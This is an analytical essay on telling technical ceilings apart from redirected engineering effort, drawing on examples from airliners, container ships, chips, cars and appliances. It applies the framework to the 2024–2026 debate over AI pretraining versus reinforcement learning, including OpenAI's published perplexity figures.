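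Special builds show what engineers can do without the usual limits on cost, fuel or heat. Concorde, overclocked chips and the 33-knot container ships all beat the ordinary figure for their kind, so none of those ordinary figures was an absolute maximum. There can still be a practical ceiling if going higher takes a prohibitive amount of money, fuel or power. It is therefore more useful to ask what the extra performance requires. Intel's fastest desktop chips, for example, use much more power. Some special builds also use a different approach. A 50-megapixel camera with a much larger sensor is poor evidence of how many useful pixels would fit in a compact camera.

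### Staff and money

Records of spending and staffing are the most direct evidence. Steady spending with little progress, as with phthalic anhydride after 1958, points to a ceiling, while engineers moving to other work, as when Intel cancelled Tejas, points to redirection. But engineers may leave because they expect a ceiling, whether or not one is near.

Clayton Christensen's 1992 study of disk drives compared companies that used ferrite read-write heads in the 1970s and 1980s. Some decided that ferrite was nearly exhausted and switched to thin-film heads, while others kept refining ferrite and got far more performance out of it. The S-curve for ferrite therefore flattened at different levels in different companies. Christensen concluded that a lack of progress may result from a forecast that a technology is maturing, rather than lead to it. The companies that switched early gained no strategic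 advantage over those that stayed with ferrite.

This is strong evidence of redirected effort, because the companies worked on the same component under the same physics, and a ceiling can't explain why some stopped at a level that others passed. The industry eventually replaced ferrite with thin film, so ferrite probably had a limit, but a higher one than the companies that left early thought. When several producers share a technology, it is worth checking whether they all went flat at the same level.

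Even good spending records can mislead an analyst who credits the effort to the wrong metric. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. They found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Density kept doubling at about the same pace, so researchers' productivity must have fallen more than 18-fold. This is the reverse of redirected effort, because producers kept the metric rising steadily by putting far more work into it.

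Suppose all the researchers worked on density in the 1970s and only a third of them do now, while the rest work on energy use and other goals. Then the effort spent on density has grown 6-fold rather than 18-fold, and productivity has fallen only 6-fold. This shift is unlikely to explain the whole decline, because productivity would have stayed constant only if about one in 18 of the researchers counted today worked on density.

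The bias can be much worse for a metric that producers have neglected. An analyst who assumed that all the work of car engineers between 1985 and 2004 went into fuel economy would have found them only a fifth as productive as they appear when measured by the movement of Knittel's surface. The analyst would have mistaken the shift towards power and weight for a shortage of ideas.

Companies often keep their budgets secret, but their products can show what their engineers worked on. Coccia describes how Knight compared the performance of new and old computers to show that the new ones were better, then compared their parts and structure to find which changes made them better.

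### Buyers' choices

If a producer offers more of the metric and nobody wants it, a ceiling is unlikely to be why the metric went flat. The airlines' choice between Boeing's two designs of 2002 was close to an ideal experiment, because both designs used the same new technology. Most sales evidence is harder to interpret. Buyers may reject a faster product because of its price, and the price may be high because the technology is near a limit. Strong sales don't prove that more of a metric is still useful either, because buyers may follow specifications that tell them little, as Hsee and colleagues found.

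### How appliances responded to prices and rules

A neglected metric should improve within some years of becoming more valuable, while a metric at its ceiling should hardly move. Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1999), in *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change*, studied how the energy efficiency of household appliances responded to energy prices and government standards. From Sears catalogues published between 1958 and 1993, they collected the prices and specifications of 735 room air conditioners, 275 central air conditioners and 415 gas water heaters. They then fitted a trade-off surface to each product:

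$$\ln k = \alpha + \beta_1 \ln f + \beta_2 \ln c + \text{other features}$$

Here $k$ is the cost of building a model, $f$ its rate of energy use and $c$ its cooling or heating capacity. They estimated $k$ by dividing the catalogue price by an index of manufacturers' labour, material and capital costs, which assumes that profit margins stayed constant.

The equation gives the trade-off between energy use and cost. In 1975, cutting an appliance's energy use by 10 percent added 4 percent to the cost of a room air conditioner, 12 percent to that of a central one and 40 percent to that of a gas water heater.

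Newell and colleagues let the surface change in two ways. It could move, so that appliances became both cheaper and more efficient, or it could tilt, so that saving energy added less to the cost than before. We would expect redirected research to produce a tilt. Manufacturers could also change their design choices by picking a different point on an unchanged surface.

Between 1960 and 1980 the average room air conditioner became much cheaper but only slightly more efficient. Over the next ten years its efficiency rose substantially, while its price fell only slightly. Someone tracking only efficiency could have mistaken the first period for the approach to a ceiling.

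Neither energy prices nor standards measurably changed the overall pace of innovation, but prices did affect its direction for both kinds of air conditioner. After a 10 percent rise in the relative price of electricity, the extra cost of making a room air conditioner 10 percent more efficient fell from about 4 percent to 3.6 percent, with a lag of three years. For water heaters, Newell and colleagues found no such effect.

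They also simulated what would have happened if energy prices had stayed at their 1973 level and if the government had set no efficiency standards:

| Rise in average energy efficiency, 1973–1993 | Room air conditioners | Central air conditioners (to 1988) | Gas water heaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 30% | 59% | 11% |
| Due to energy prices | 8% | 16% | 5% |
| Due to standards | 7% | – | 8% |
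| Due to neither | 13% | 37% | −1% |

The parts don't add up exactly because the model is not linear. Energy prices account for between a quarter and a half of the gains, so efficiency had not reached a ceiling in the early 1970s. But for air conditioners, the largest part of the gains came from neither prices nor standards, and Newell and colleagues, who had no data on research spending, could not say what caused it.

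The figures for standards are weaker evidence of untapped technical potential. Congress passed the standards in 1987, and manufacturers seem to have met them mainly by dropping their least efficient models, which raises average efficiency without any new engineering. The estimate also includes the effects of anything else that changed between 1987 and 1990.

A metric may also stay flat after a price change without having reached a ceiling, because buyers lack information or manufacturers need time to redesign their products. Before the government required energy labels, the efficiency of room air conditioners hardly changed with the price of electricity. Afterwards it changed about as much as theory predicts for buyers who minimise their total costs, though mostly after a lag of three to five years. The labels may not explain the whole difference, since the efficiency of central air conditioners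 changed with electricity prices without them.

### The distance to a theoretical limit

A known limit helps most when it applies to the metric itself and to the approach in use, as diffraction does for small camera sensors. Practical difficulty often starts long before any absolute limit, as with drag on airliners. The limit may also apply to a different metric. For example, the estimate by Ho and colleagues of how energy-efficient chips could become implies little about how fast their clocks could run.

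A new principle can remove the limits on an approach. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, simulate inventors who create new ideas by combining old ones, using each basic idea no more than once in any invention. Ten basic ideas allow 1,023 combinations. Once inventors have used them all, further effort achieves nothing until scientists discover an eleventh basic idea, which raises the maximum to 2,047. An outsider watching such a stall can't know when the next basic idea will arrive.

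### When a nearby limit causes the redirection

A serious objection to this distinction is that a ceiling usually shows up as redirected effort. As a metric nears a limit, each further gain requires giving up more of everything else, so engineers turn to other attributes. On this view, asking which of the two caused a flat stretch makes no sense.

Flat stretches can have different causes, though the objection is right about many cases, including a drone that is already close to its maximum payload. Producers keep improving a metric until the exchange rate becomes worse than buyers will accept, so the metric can go flat because the rate has become steeper or because buyers have become less willing to accept it. To tell these apart, it helps to know how steep the rate has become and whether it changed before the metric went flat.

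The trade-off between speed and fuel use hardly changed for ships. The power a ship needed rose roughly with the cube of its speed in both 1972 and 2008, and the main change was in the price of fuel. For chips, the trade-off between clock speed and power got worse when the supply voltage stopped falling. Ships are therefore a better example of redirection than chips, although producers in both industries moved their effort elsewhere.

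Steepness also determines how strongly a metric will respond if conditions change again. Suppose that each 1 percent of energy saved adds $b$ percent to the cost of an appliance. With $p$ as the lifetime price of energy, a buyer who minimises the total of purchase cost and energy bill, $Af^{-b} + pf$, will choose

$$f = \left(\frac{bA}{p}\right)^{1/(1+b)}$$

At the exchange rates of 1975, a 10 percent rise in energy prices would raise the efficiency that such buyers choose by 7 percent for room air conditioners, 4 percent for central ones and 2 percent for water heaters. This helps explain why energy prices in the simulations raised the efficiency of water heaters by only 5 percent and that of room air conditioners by 8 percent, even though the relative price of gas rose by 69 percent and that of electricity by only 24 percent.

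Cars and ships fit the same pattern. Extra power reduces a car's fuel economy only a little, and average horsepower rose a great deal while gasoline was cheap. Container ships sped up only slightly in the boom of 2021 and 2022, and extra speed increases their fuel use much more. But the boom was much shorter than the period of cheap gasoline, and ports were congested, so the larger fuel penalty is only part of the explanation.

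Analysts have to estimate the trade-off between metrics from existing designs, which can make a neglected metric look harder to improve than it is. If nobody has researched payload for ten years, adding another kilogram will seem to require a large sacrifice in other metrics, partly because of that neglect.

### Does structure matter more than effort?

Basnet and Magee raise a different objection. They argue that a technology's rate of progress depends on how its parts fit together rather than on how much effort goes into it. If they are right, a flat metric would have little to do with where engineers chose to work.

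*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) models a product as a set of components in which changing one also changes the cost of others. Inventors pick a component at random, draw new random costs for it and every component that depends on it, and keep the change only if the combined cost falls. The more components a change affects, the less often it succeeds. In the simplest version of the model, doubling the number of attempts halves the product's cost if every component is independent, but cuts it by only about 20 percent if each change affects three components.

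Basnet and Magee turned this into a formula for the yearly rate of improvement of a technology:

$$K_J = \frac{A_J}{d_J}\,K$$

$K$ is the growth rate of a pool of ideas that all technologies share, $d_J$ is the number of components that a typical change affects, and $A_J$ measures how strongly performance depends on size. Making a chip's features 10 percent smaller raises its computing speed per unit of volume by 37 percent, while making a combustion engine 10 percent larger raises its power per unit of volume by 10 percent at most. Basnet and Magee estimate that $A_J$ is three to four times as large for chips as for engines. Chips have improved about seven times as fast, so in the formula a difference in $d_J$ would have to account for the remaining factor of about two.

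Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, tested how interactions between components affect the rate of improvement in 27 technologies, which ranged from 3 to 65 percent a year. They counted six words that often signal a conflict between components, such as "prevent" and "overcome", in about 100 highly cited patents for each technology. Aircraft patents used these words most often. Technologies whose patents used them less tended to improve faster, with a correlation of 0.56. That explains about 31 percent of the variation, which is respectable for such a crude measure, but other causes could account for the rest.

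The evidence for the claim about effort is weaker. Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, measured effort by the number of US patents issued in each of 28 technologies between 1976 and 2013. Basnet and Magee cite the paper's finding that this number did not correlate with the rate of improvement. Patent counts are a rough guide to spending, and comparing batteries with aircraft can't show what would happen if aircraft engineers switched from improving speed to reducing fuel use.

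The metrics in these studies also combine several attributes, such as output per dollar or energy per unit of volume, so they reflect movement of the whole trade-off surface more than a single headline metric would. They would capture most of the progress chipmakers made by adding cores, even with the clock rate flat. The model also requires total inventive effort to keep growing along with the pool of ideas, so effort does matter for technology as a whole.

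Structure may therefore set how fast the surface moves, while effort sets the direction. That would fit Newell and colleagues' finding that energy prices changed the direction of innovation in air conditioners but not its overall rate. Basnet and Magee's argument gives good reason to doubt that extra spending can speed up a whole technology, but redirected effort could still flatten one of its metrics.

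In McNerney and colleagues' simulations, a product's cost can also go flat without a ceiling or redirected effort. When one component is much harder to improve than the rest, it eventually accounts for most of the total cost. The total then stays almost level for long periods and drops sharply when an attempt to improve that component succeeds. A few flat years are therefore weak evidence for either explanation, particularly when a product has one obvious bottleneck.

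### The tests applied to five technologies

For cars, the table covers the fall in horsepower during the 1970s and its recovery. The exchange rate row gives the approximate effect of a 1 percent increase in the metric.

| | Airliner speed | Container-ship speed | Chip clock rate | Car horsepower | Camera megapixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did other attributes improve? | Yes: fuel per seat fell by half | Yes: fuel per container fell by over 90% | Yes, but efficiency gains slowed | Yes: fuel economy rose quickly | Yes: low-light pictures improved |
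| Did special builds do better? | Yes: Concorde | Yes: 29- and 33-knot ships | Yes, with much more heat | Yes: cars with larger engines | Yes, with larger sensors |
| Where did effort go? | Fuel savings | Larger, slower hulls | More cores | Smaller engines, cleaner exhaust | Sensors and software |
| Did buyers refuse more? | Yes: the Sonic Cruiser | Partly: Maersk laid up fast ships | Unclear: Intel dropped its 4 GHz chip before sale | Yes, partly because of insurance costs | No: higher counts still attracted buyers |
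| Did it respond to prices or rules? | Hardly: speeds stayed flat when fuel was cheap | Slightly | No clear test | Strongly | No clear test |
| How near is a limit? | Drag rises steeply before Mach 1 | No fixed limit, but wave resistance rises steeply | No fixed maximum, but heat is a tight constraint | Far: average power has since more than doubled from its low | Near for small sensors |
| Exchange rate | 0.25% more fuel per km at economical speeds, 2% at Mach 0.94 | 2% more fuel per mile | 3% more power if voltage must rise too | 0.25% lower fuel economy | More noise in dim light |
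| Most likely cause | Redirection, because speed had become expensive | Mostly redirection | A physical constraint, then redirection | Mostly redirection, after emission rules | Buyers had enough detail, and diffraction limited further gains |

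## Where AI training effort went in 2024 and 2025

In November 2024, journalists at The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that leading AI laboratories were getting disappointing results from larger pretraining runs. One possible explanation is that pretraining was approaching a performance ceiling. Another is that the laboratories had redirected their effort to reinforcement learning, which at the time gave more improvement per dollar.

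### Reports of disappointing models

Much of the reporting concerned Orion, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Bloomberg's story, which NDTV also ran as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are struggling to build more advanced AI*, relied on anonymous sources. They said Orion had done badly on coding questions unlike those in its training data and was a smaller advance than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3.5. Google's next Gemini model was also falling short of the company's expectations. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus beat its predecessor, but by less than its size and cost should have allowed. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* quotes a similar account of Orion that OpenAI employees gave The Information.

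These sources were judging how useful the models were, and none mentioned pretraining loss. OpenAI was also still post-training Orion when Bloomberg published. The sources' accounts are good evidence that the laboratories were disappointed, but weak evidence that the loss had stopped falling.

Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start Safe Superintelligence, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued (Hu and Tong, 2024, *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*). He returned to the subject on 13 December at the NeurIPS conference in Vancouver (The Express Tribune, 2024, *OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever predicts major shift in AI development*). "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end," he said (CEOInterviews, *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*). His reason was that computing power keeps growing but "we have but one internet", and he thought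 the field had reached "peak data".

The journalist Garrison Lovely (2024) points out in *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall?* that Safe Superintelligence had much less money than its competitors, so Sutskever stood to gain if people stopped believing in scale. The people who disagreed with him had interests too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted "There is no wall", and Dario Amodei's company, Anthropic, was reportedly raising billions of dollars when he predicted that scaling would probably continue.

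### What a shortage of text would do

A fixed supply of text would slow pretraining gradually. The Chinchilla formula has separate terms for parameters and text, so a developer who runs out of text can still lower the loss by building a larger model. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, an essay about GPT-4.5, relays reports that GPT-4 used 280 billion parameters for each token and trained on 13 trillion tokens. With those figures and the constants that Sardana and colleagues used, the formula predicts:

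| Training compute | Fall in loss if text grows too | Fall in loss with the same text |
|---|---|---|
| First tenfold increase | 0.041 | 0.031 |
| Second tenfold increase | 0.029 | 0.014 |

Without new text, the developer loses about a quarter of the first gain and half of the second. OpenAI is thought to have used about ten times as much pretraining compute for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4, so a shortage of text alone should not have stopped progress at that scale. The calculation applies the formula far beyond the range of models Hoffmann and colleagues trained, and it ignores differences in text quality. Bloomberg's sources blamed Orion's weak coding partly on a lack of code to train on, which a formula for average loss can't capture.

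### Checking GPT-4.5 against the trend

GPT-4.5 had a poor reception. OpenAI's launch video drew attention to how little the model improved on GPT-4o, and it did worse than o3-mini, a reasoning model that was 50 times cheaper. About six weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI said he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

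GPT-4o and o3-mini had benefited from up to two years of other improvements since GPT-4, so comparing them with GPT-4.5 can't show what the extra pretraining achieved. To try to isolate that effect, the essay uses eight text-only Llama 3 models, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, that Meta released within eight months in 2024. Methods probably changed little in that time, so differences in the models' scores should mostly reflect training compute. The essay fits a trend to their benchmark scores and extends it to GPT-4.5's estimated compute. GPT-4.5 is on the trend or slightly above it.

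One weakness of the method is that OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, and the estimate of about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations depends on another estimate, for GPT-4. Another is that the method extrapolates well beyond the fitted trend. If Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, as it did the 8-billion-parameter one, that model took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. GPT-4.5's compute would then be about seven times that at the end of the trend.

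Post-training is a bigger problem for this test. One reader commented that it had become more effective and perhaps more focused on the benchmarks, so outsiders can't separate its effects without access to the base models. Better post-training could have put GPT-4.5 on the trend even if pretraining had become less productive. GPT-4.5's result is evidence against an abrupt ceiling, but the test could easily miss a moderate slowdown.

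### Why reinforcement learning was cheaper

Progress in pretraining can also slow because developers stop increasing the compute they use for it. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI. The largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, or about 56-fold over the same period, but they did not always produce the best models. For a model like GPT-4, the Chinchilla formula predicts that tripling the compute lowers loss by about 0.02, and that increasing it 56-fold lowers loss by about 0.06. A pause in scaling could therefore explain much of a slow decline in loss, even if the returns to compute had stayed the same.

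Epoch AI explains the pause by comparing costs. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The new methods behind reasoning models then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's example, a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train, so tripling post-training adds $4 million, while tripling pretraining adds $400 million.

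Epoch AI also estimates that the new methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining, which would cut the cost in the example from $202 million to $22 million. OpenAI could therefore train GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 and get better results in coding and search.

These figures are only illustrative. The tenfold saving comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks, and GPT-4.5 probably cost more than $200 million. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Running 70,000 chips for 125 days, near the middle of those ranges, would cost $420 million at $2 per chip per hour.

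OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch AI thinks it lacked the post-training data and the compute for experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model. Epoch AI also thinks OpenAI was short of time, because Anthropic was ahead in coding and people had expected a model called GPT-5 since 2023. The lower cost of running a smaller model may also have mattered, but Epoch AI is unsure how much, because OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a small one.

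The comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so the company was not cutting research. At $420 million, GPT-4.5's final run would have taken about 8 percent of the 2024 total. It is also unclear what counts as training compute. If a large model writes training text for a smaller one, some of the large model's compute arguably belongs in the smaller model's total.

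### One base model for eighteen months

Kourabi and Patel of SemiAnalysis say in *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026) that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that all the gains in these models over 18 months came from post-training. Their account fits an April 2026 remark by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described GPT-5.5 as "a new base" (quoted in *GPT 6*, a page that tracks OpenAI's releases). Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o took between 1 and 5 × 10²⁵ operations, 5 to 25 times fewer than the estimate for GPT-4.5. If Kourabi and Patel are right, OpenAI's main products improved a great deal while the pretraining loss of their shared base model stayed the same.

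Kourabi and Patel also write that OpenAI has now "fixed their pretraining problems". They don't describe the problems, but this suggests that OpenAI had wanted a better base model and failed to produce one. Technical trouble at one company is a different explanation from a limit on the whole field or a deliberate shift of effort. It could have made reinforcement learning more attractive to OpenAI than to its competitors.

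Other companies kept scaling pretraining. According to Kourabi and Patel, Google, Anthropic and xAI all got significant gains from it. They estimate that post-training Gemini 2.5 Pro took Google less than 5 percent as much compute as pretraining it. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data with an estimated training compute above 10²⁶ operations. As with the ferrite heads in Christensen's study, some producers kept improving a technology after another had turned to something else, which is hard to explain by a limit that applied to all of them.

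The evidence from xAI is mixed, though. Its next model, Grok 4, had more pretraining data than any earlier model, but Transformer reports that evaluators did not find it much better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers attribute this to weaker algorithms at xAI.

A shortage of chips also limited how fast pretraining could grow. Josh You estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025 and would have needed at least 200,000 of them for months to train a model using 10²⁷ operations, about four times GPT-4.5's estimated compute. By one estimate, 44 percent of OpenAI's compute was going to inference. If so, the run would have used more than 70 percent of the remaining chips and left few for experiments. With reinforcement learning, OpenAI could improve its models using the chips it had.

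### What OpenAI's research chiefs said

Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, wrote in 2025 that pretraining was not dead but "just waiting for reasoning to catch up to log-linear returns". With log-linear returns, each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount of performance. He thought reasoning was still improving faster than that because researchers had not yet used up the easy gains. McGrew had left OpenAI by then, so he had less reason than a current executive to defend its strategy.

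His successor, Mark Chen, was more specific in a December 2025 episode of the Core Memory podcast, *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next*. Chen said OpenAI had spent the previous half year "supercharging" its pretraining with a new team of top researchers. He claimed the company could now easily match Google's Gemini 3 in pretraining. He also said exploratory research used more of OpenAI's compute than training its released models did.

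Chen had an incentive to sound confident, because Google had released Gemini 3 only days earlier and OpenAI was competing for researchers with Meta, which was offering them several times as much money. But his description of the half-year effort implied that pretraining had needed attention. Because this was unflattering to OpenAI, the description is more credible than his claim about Gemini 3, for which he gave no figures. It doesn't show whether OpenAI had neglected pretraining by choice or had struggled with it.

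In Latent Space's *OpenAI’s Research Playbook* (June 2026), Chen rejected the idea that pretraining was dead. He argued that researchers had overcome every earlier bottleneck and that scaling laws, the formulas that relate performance to compute, had held over almost ten orders of magnitude. This record makes a sudden failure less likely, but scaling could still reach a limit at the next order of magnitude.

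### Ord's case that reinforcement learning is a poor substitute

Toby Ord agrees that developers moved their effort to reinforcement learning, but he thinks they replaced a productive kind of scaling with a much less productive one. In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), he notes that pretraining compute grew a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, but only another tenfold for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI then "quietly retired". This shows only that developers stopped scaling up pretraining, so the returns to pretraining may not have fallen.

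Ord concluded from OpenAI's charts for o1 that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. His *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* extends the comparison to o3, whose chart fits this rule. Scores on a maths contest rose from about 26 to 88 percent as reinforcement learning increased 10,000-fold. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o3 could match o1's scores with a third of the tokens.

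Two older studies suggest that 100 times as much training compute is worth about 1,000 times as much inference. Ord combines the two ratios:

| Equivalent gain | Pretraining compute | Inference compute | Reinforcement learning compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT generation | 100× | 1,000× | 1,000,000× |
| Half a generation | 10× | about 30× | 1,000× |

By these figures, multiplying pretraining by $k$ is worth as much as multiplying reinforcement learning by $k^3$.

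Ord suggests that reinforcement learning is inefficient because it gives a model so little information. In pretraining, every token shows the model what the right answer was. In reinforcement learning on a task that the model either passes or fails, the model writes a long answer and then receives a single result. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, that result carries

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

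bits of information. This is 1 bit when $p$ is 50 percent and 0.47 bits when it is 90 percent. Ord's estimates of the most a model can learn per token are therefore very far apart:

| Kind of training | Bits per token, at most |
|---|---|
| Start of pretraining | 16 |
| Most of pretraining | about 3 |
| Reinforcement learning, answers of 10,000 tokens | 0.0001 |
| Reinforcement learning, tasks of a million tokens | 0.000001 |

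Ord points out that these are upper limits and that a model may learn much less from ordinary text. Some bits are also more useful than others. Knowing whether a proof works, for example, is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty online comment. He expects the main drawback to be a loss of breadth, because reinforcement learning improves the skills that developers choose to train, whereas pretraining covers every subject people write about.

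### The replies to Ord

Ord partly answers Epoch AI's objection to the unlabelled o1 charts by reproducing a version with relative numbers, which confirms that both charts cover a 100-fold range. Epoch AI's point about better algorithms is stronger, because reinforcement learning was such a small part of the cost of o1 and o3 that OpenAI had little reason to make it efficient.

A commenter named Jacob found a gap in Ord's explanation in the discussion under *How well does RL scale?*, the blog version of the paper. If reinforcement learning always gave a ten-thousandth as much information, its curve would start later but rise just as steeply as the one for pretraining:

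$$a\log\frac{C}{10{,}000} = a\log C - a\log 10{,}000$$

Here $C$ is compute and $a$ is the gain per unit of $\log C$. The curve would become less steep only if reinforcement learning became less efficient as training went on.

Ord accepted this and suggested that longer answers could be part of the cause. As DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, was trained, its answers grew steadily from 500 tokens to about 9,000. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of training steps $n$, total compute grows with $n^2$. A developer who uses 100 times as much compute gets only ten times as many steps, and the curve is half as steep.

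That would make the exponent 2 instead of Ord's 3. Jacob guessed that the true value would be between 1.5 and 2, partly because developers could improve the training data and control the length of answers. By his estimate, a GPT generation would take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, compared with a million times by Ord's.

Even Ord's pessimistic exponent is consistent with Epoch AI's claim that reinforcement learning was a bargain in 2024. Applied to Epoch AI's illustrative model, it gives these additional costs:

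| Gain equal to | More pretraining | More reinforcement learning, starting from $2 million | More reinforcement learning, starting from $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× pretraining | $200 million | $14 million | $1.4 billion |
| 3× pretraining | $400 million | $52 million | $5.2 billion |
| 10× pretraining | $1.8 billion | $2 billion | $200 billion |

When a laboratory has spent $2 million on reinforcement learning, spending more on it is the cheaper way to get any gain up to that from about nine times as much pretraining. Once spending on reinforcement learning equals spending on pretraining, more pretraining is always cheaper. Even with an exponent of 2, matching the gain from doubling pretraining would then take another $600 million of reinforcement learning, three times what the extra pretraining would cost. The table treats the two kinds of gain as interchangeable and leaves out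 the cost of longer answers, so it is only a rough guide to what a laboratory should do.

This kind of post-training could not stay cheap for long. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale it up tenfold every four months, which would raise spending from $2 million to $200 million in eight months and to $2 billion in a year. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had already used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. In November 2025 Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to doing the same.

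Ord expected growth in compute to contribute less to AI progress from then on. Epoch AI had predicted in September 2025 that developers would return to larger training runs and that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's 2026 announcement of that model, lists pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment among the large investments.

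## What the published pretraining losses show

Until November 2026, almost nobody outside the leading AI laboratories could check whether pretraining loss had gone flat. Measuring it requires a base model's token probabilities, which developers of open models release but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not. Outsiders therefore inferred a plateau from indirect signs, such as the modest compute behind GPT-5, the poor reception of GPT-4.5, and benchmark scores, which mix the effects of pretraining and post-training.

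OpenAI published its figures on 22 November 2026. Pachocki wrote that they would show competitors more clearly where the company stood, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. On 4 December Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with his company's loss curve.

### OpenAI's 13 models

OpenAI tested 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on the same held-out text from its own codebase. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German news report, lists the main values. Perplexity is $e^L$, where $L$ is the log-perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

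| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities that Pachocki connects with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | below 2.23 | Large gains in cybersecurity and maths |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Solutions to open maths problems |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Unknown |

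Cotra, Denain and Cunningham described the series with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Before that date log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year, and afterwards by 0.156. In terms of perplexity, the yearly changes are

$$e^{-0.022} = 0.978 \qquad\text{and}\qquad e^{-0.156} = 0.856$$

or a fall of 2.2 percent a year followed by one of 14.4 percent. At the slower rate, going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years. At the faster rate it would take one. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham left an unreleased internal model out of the fit.

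The second rate is 7.1 times the first, but that ratio is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on METR's work, gives a range of 4 to 10 times, depending on how one fits the trend. The steep line covers only about nine months, so a few models determine its slope. OpenAI also describes the acceleration as steep, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

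### A flat stretch from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2

Nearly all the improvement in log-perplexity from late 2022 to February 2026 came at the very start, so a straight line describes the years before 2026 poorly. Log-perplexity fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out within a few months of each other. A fall of 0.022 a year over the whole period adds up to only 0.07.

Don't Worry About the Vase reads the chart the same way. It finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years later, and a renewed fall starting with GPT-5.3. The exception is GPT-4.5, which had about the same loss as GPT-5.5 but came out 14 months earlier.

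GPT-4.5 is a special build, like Concorde or the 33-knot container ships. It shows that OpenAI could already get well below GPT-4's loss in early 2025 by training a much larger model, so GPT-4's level was not an absolute ceiling. Cost can also set a ceiling, and OpenAI did withdraw GPT-4.5 within months. But the final training run probably cost less than a tenth of what the company spent on research and training compute in 2024. The model was expensive for what it offered, but that doesn't show that OpenAI could not afford to go further.

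The flat stretch may also contain fewer separate pretraining attempts than models. If OpenAI built o1, o3 and the early GPT-5 models on GPT-4o's base, as Kourabi and Patel report, several releases in a row would have had the same pretraining loss because they shared a base model. A chart of mostly released models also leaves out training runs that failed, so it would look the same whether OpenAI made no serious attempt at a better base model in those years or made several that went wrong.

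### Anthropic's loss kept falling

According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was relatively flat.

The two companies used different test texts, so their loss levels can't be meaningfully compared, and even the shapes of their curves are only roughly comparable. Still, this is good evidence against a ceiling for the whole field. If pretraining had run out of text or ideas in 2024, Anthropic should have been stuck as well. Anthropic probably didn't just start from a worse position and spend those years catching up to a limit OpenAI had already reached, because GPT-4.5 showed that OpenAI had not reached one.

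### Rising scores on a flat loss

OpenAI's models improved greatly while their loss hardly changed. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored 126 on it in March 2023, and GPT-5.2 scored 153 in December 2025. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Among non-reasoning models, the best score rose by only 6 points a year.

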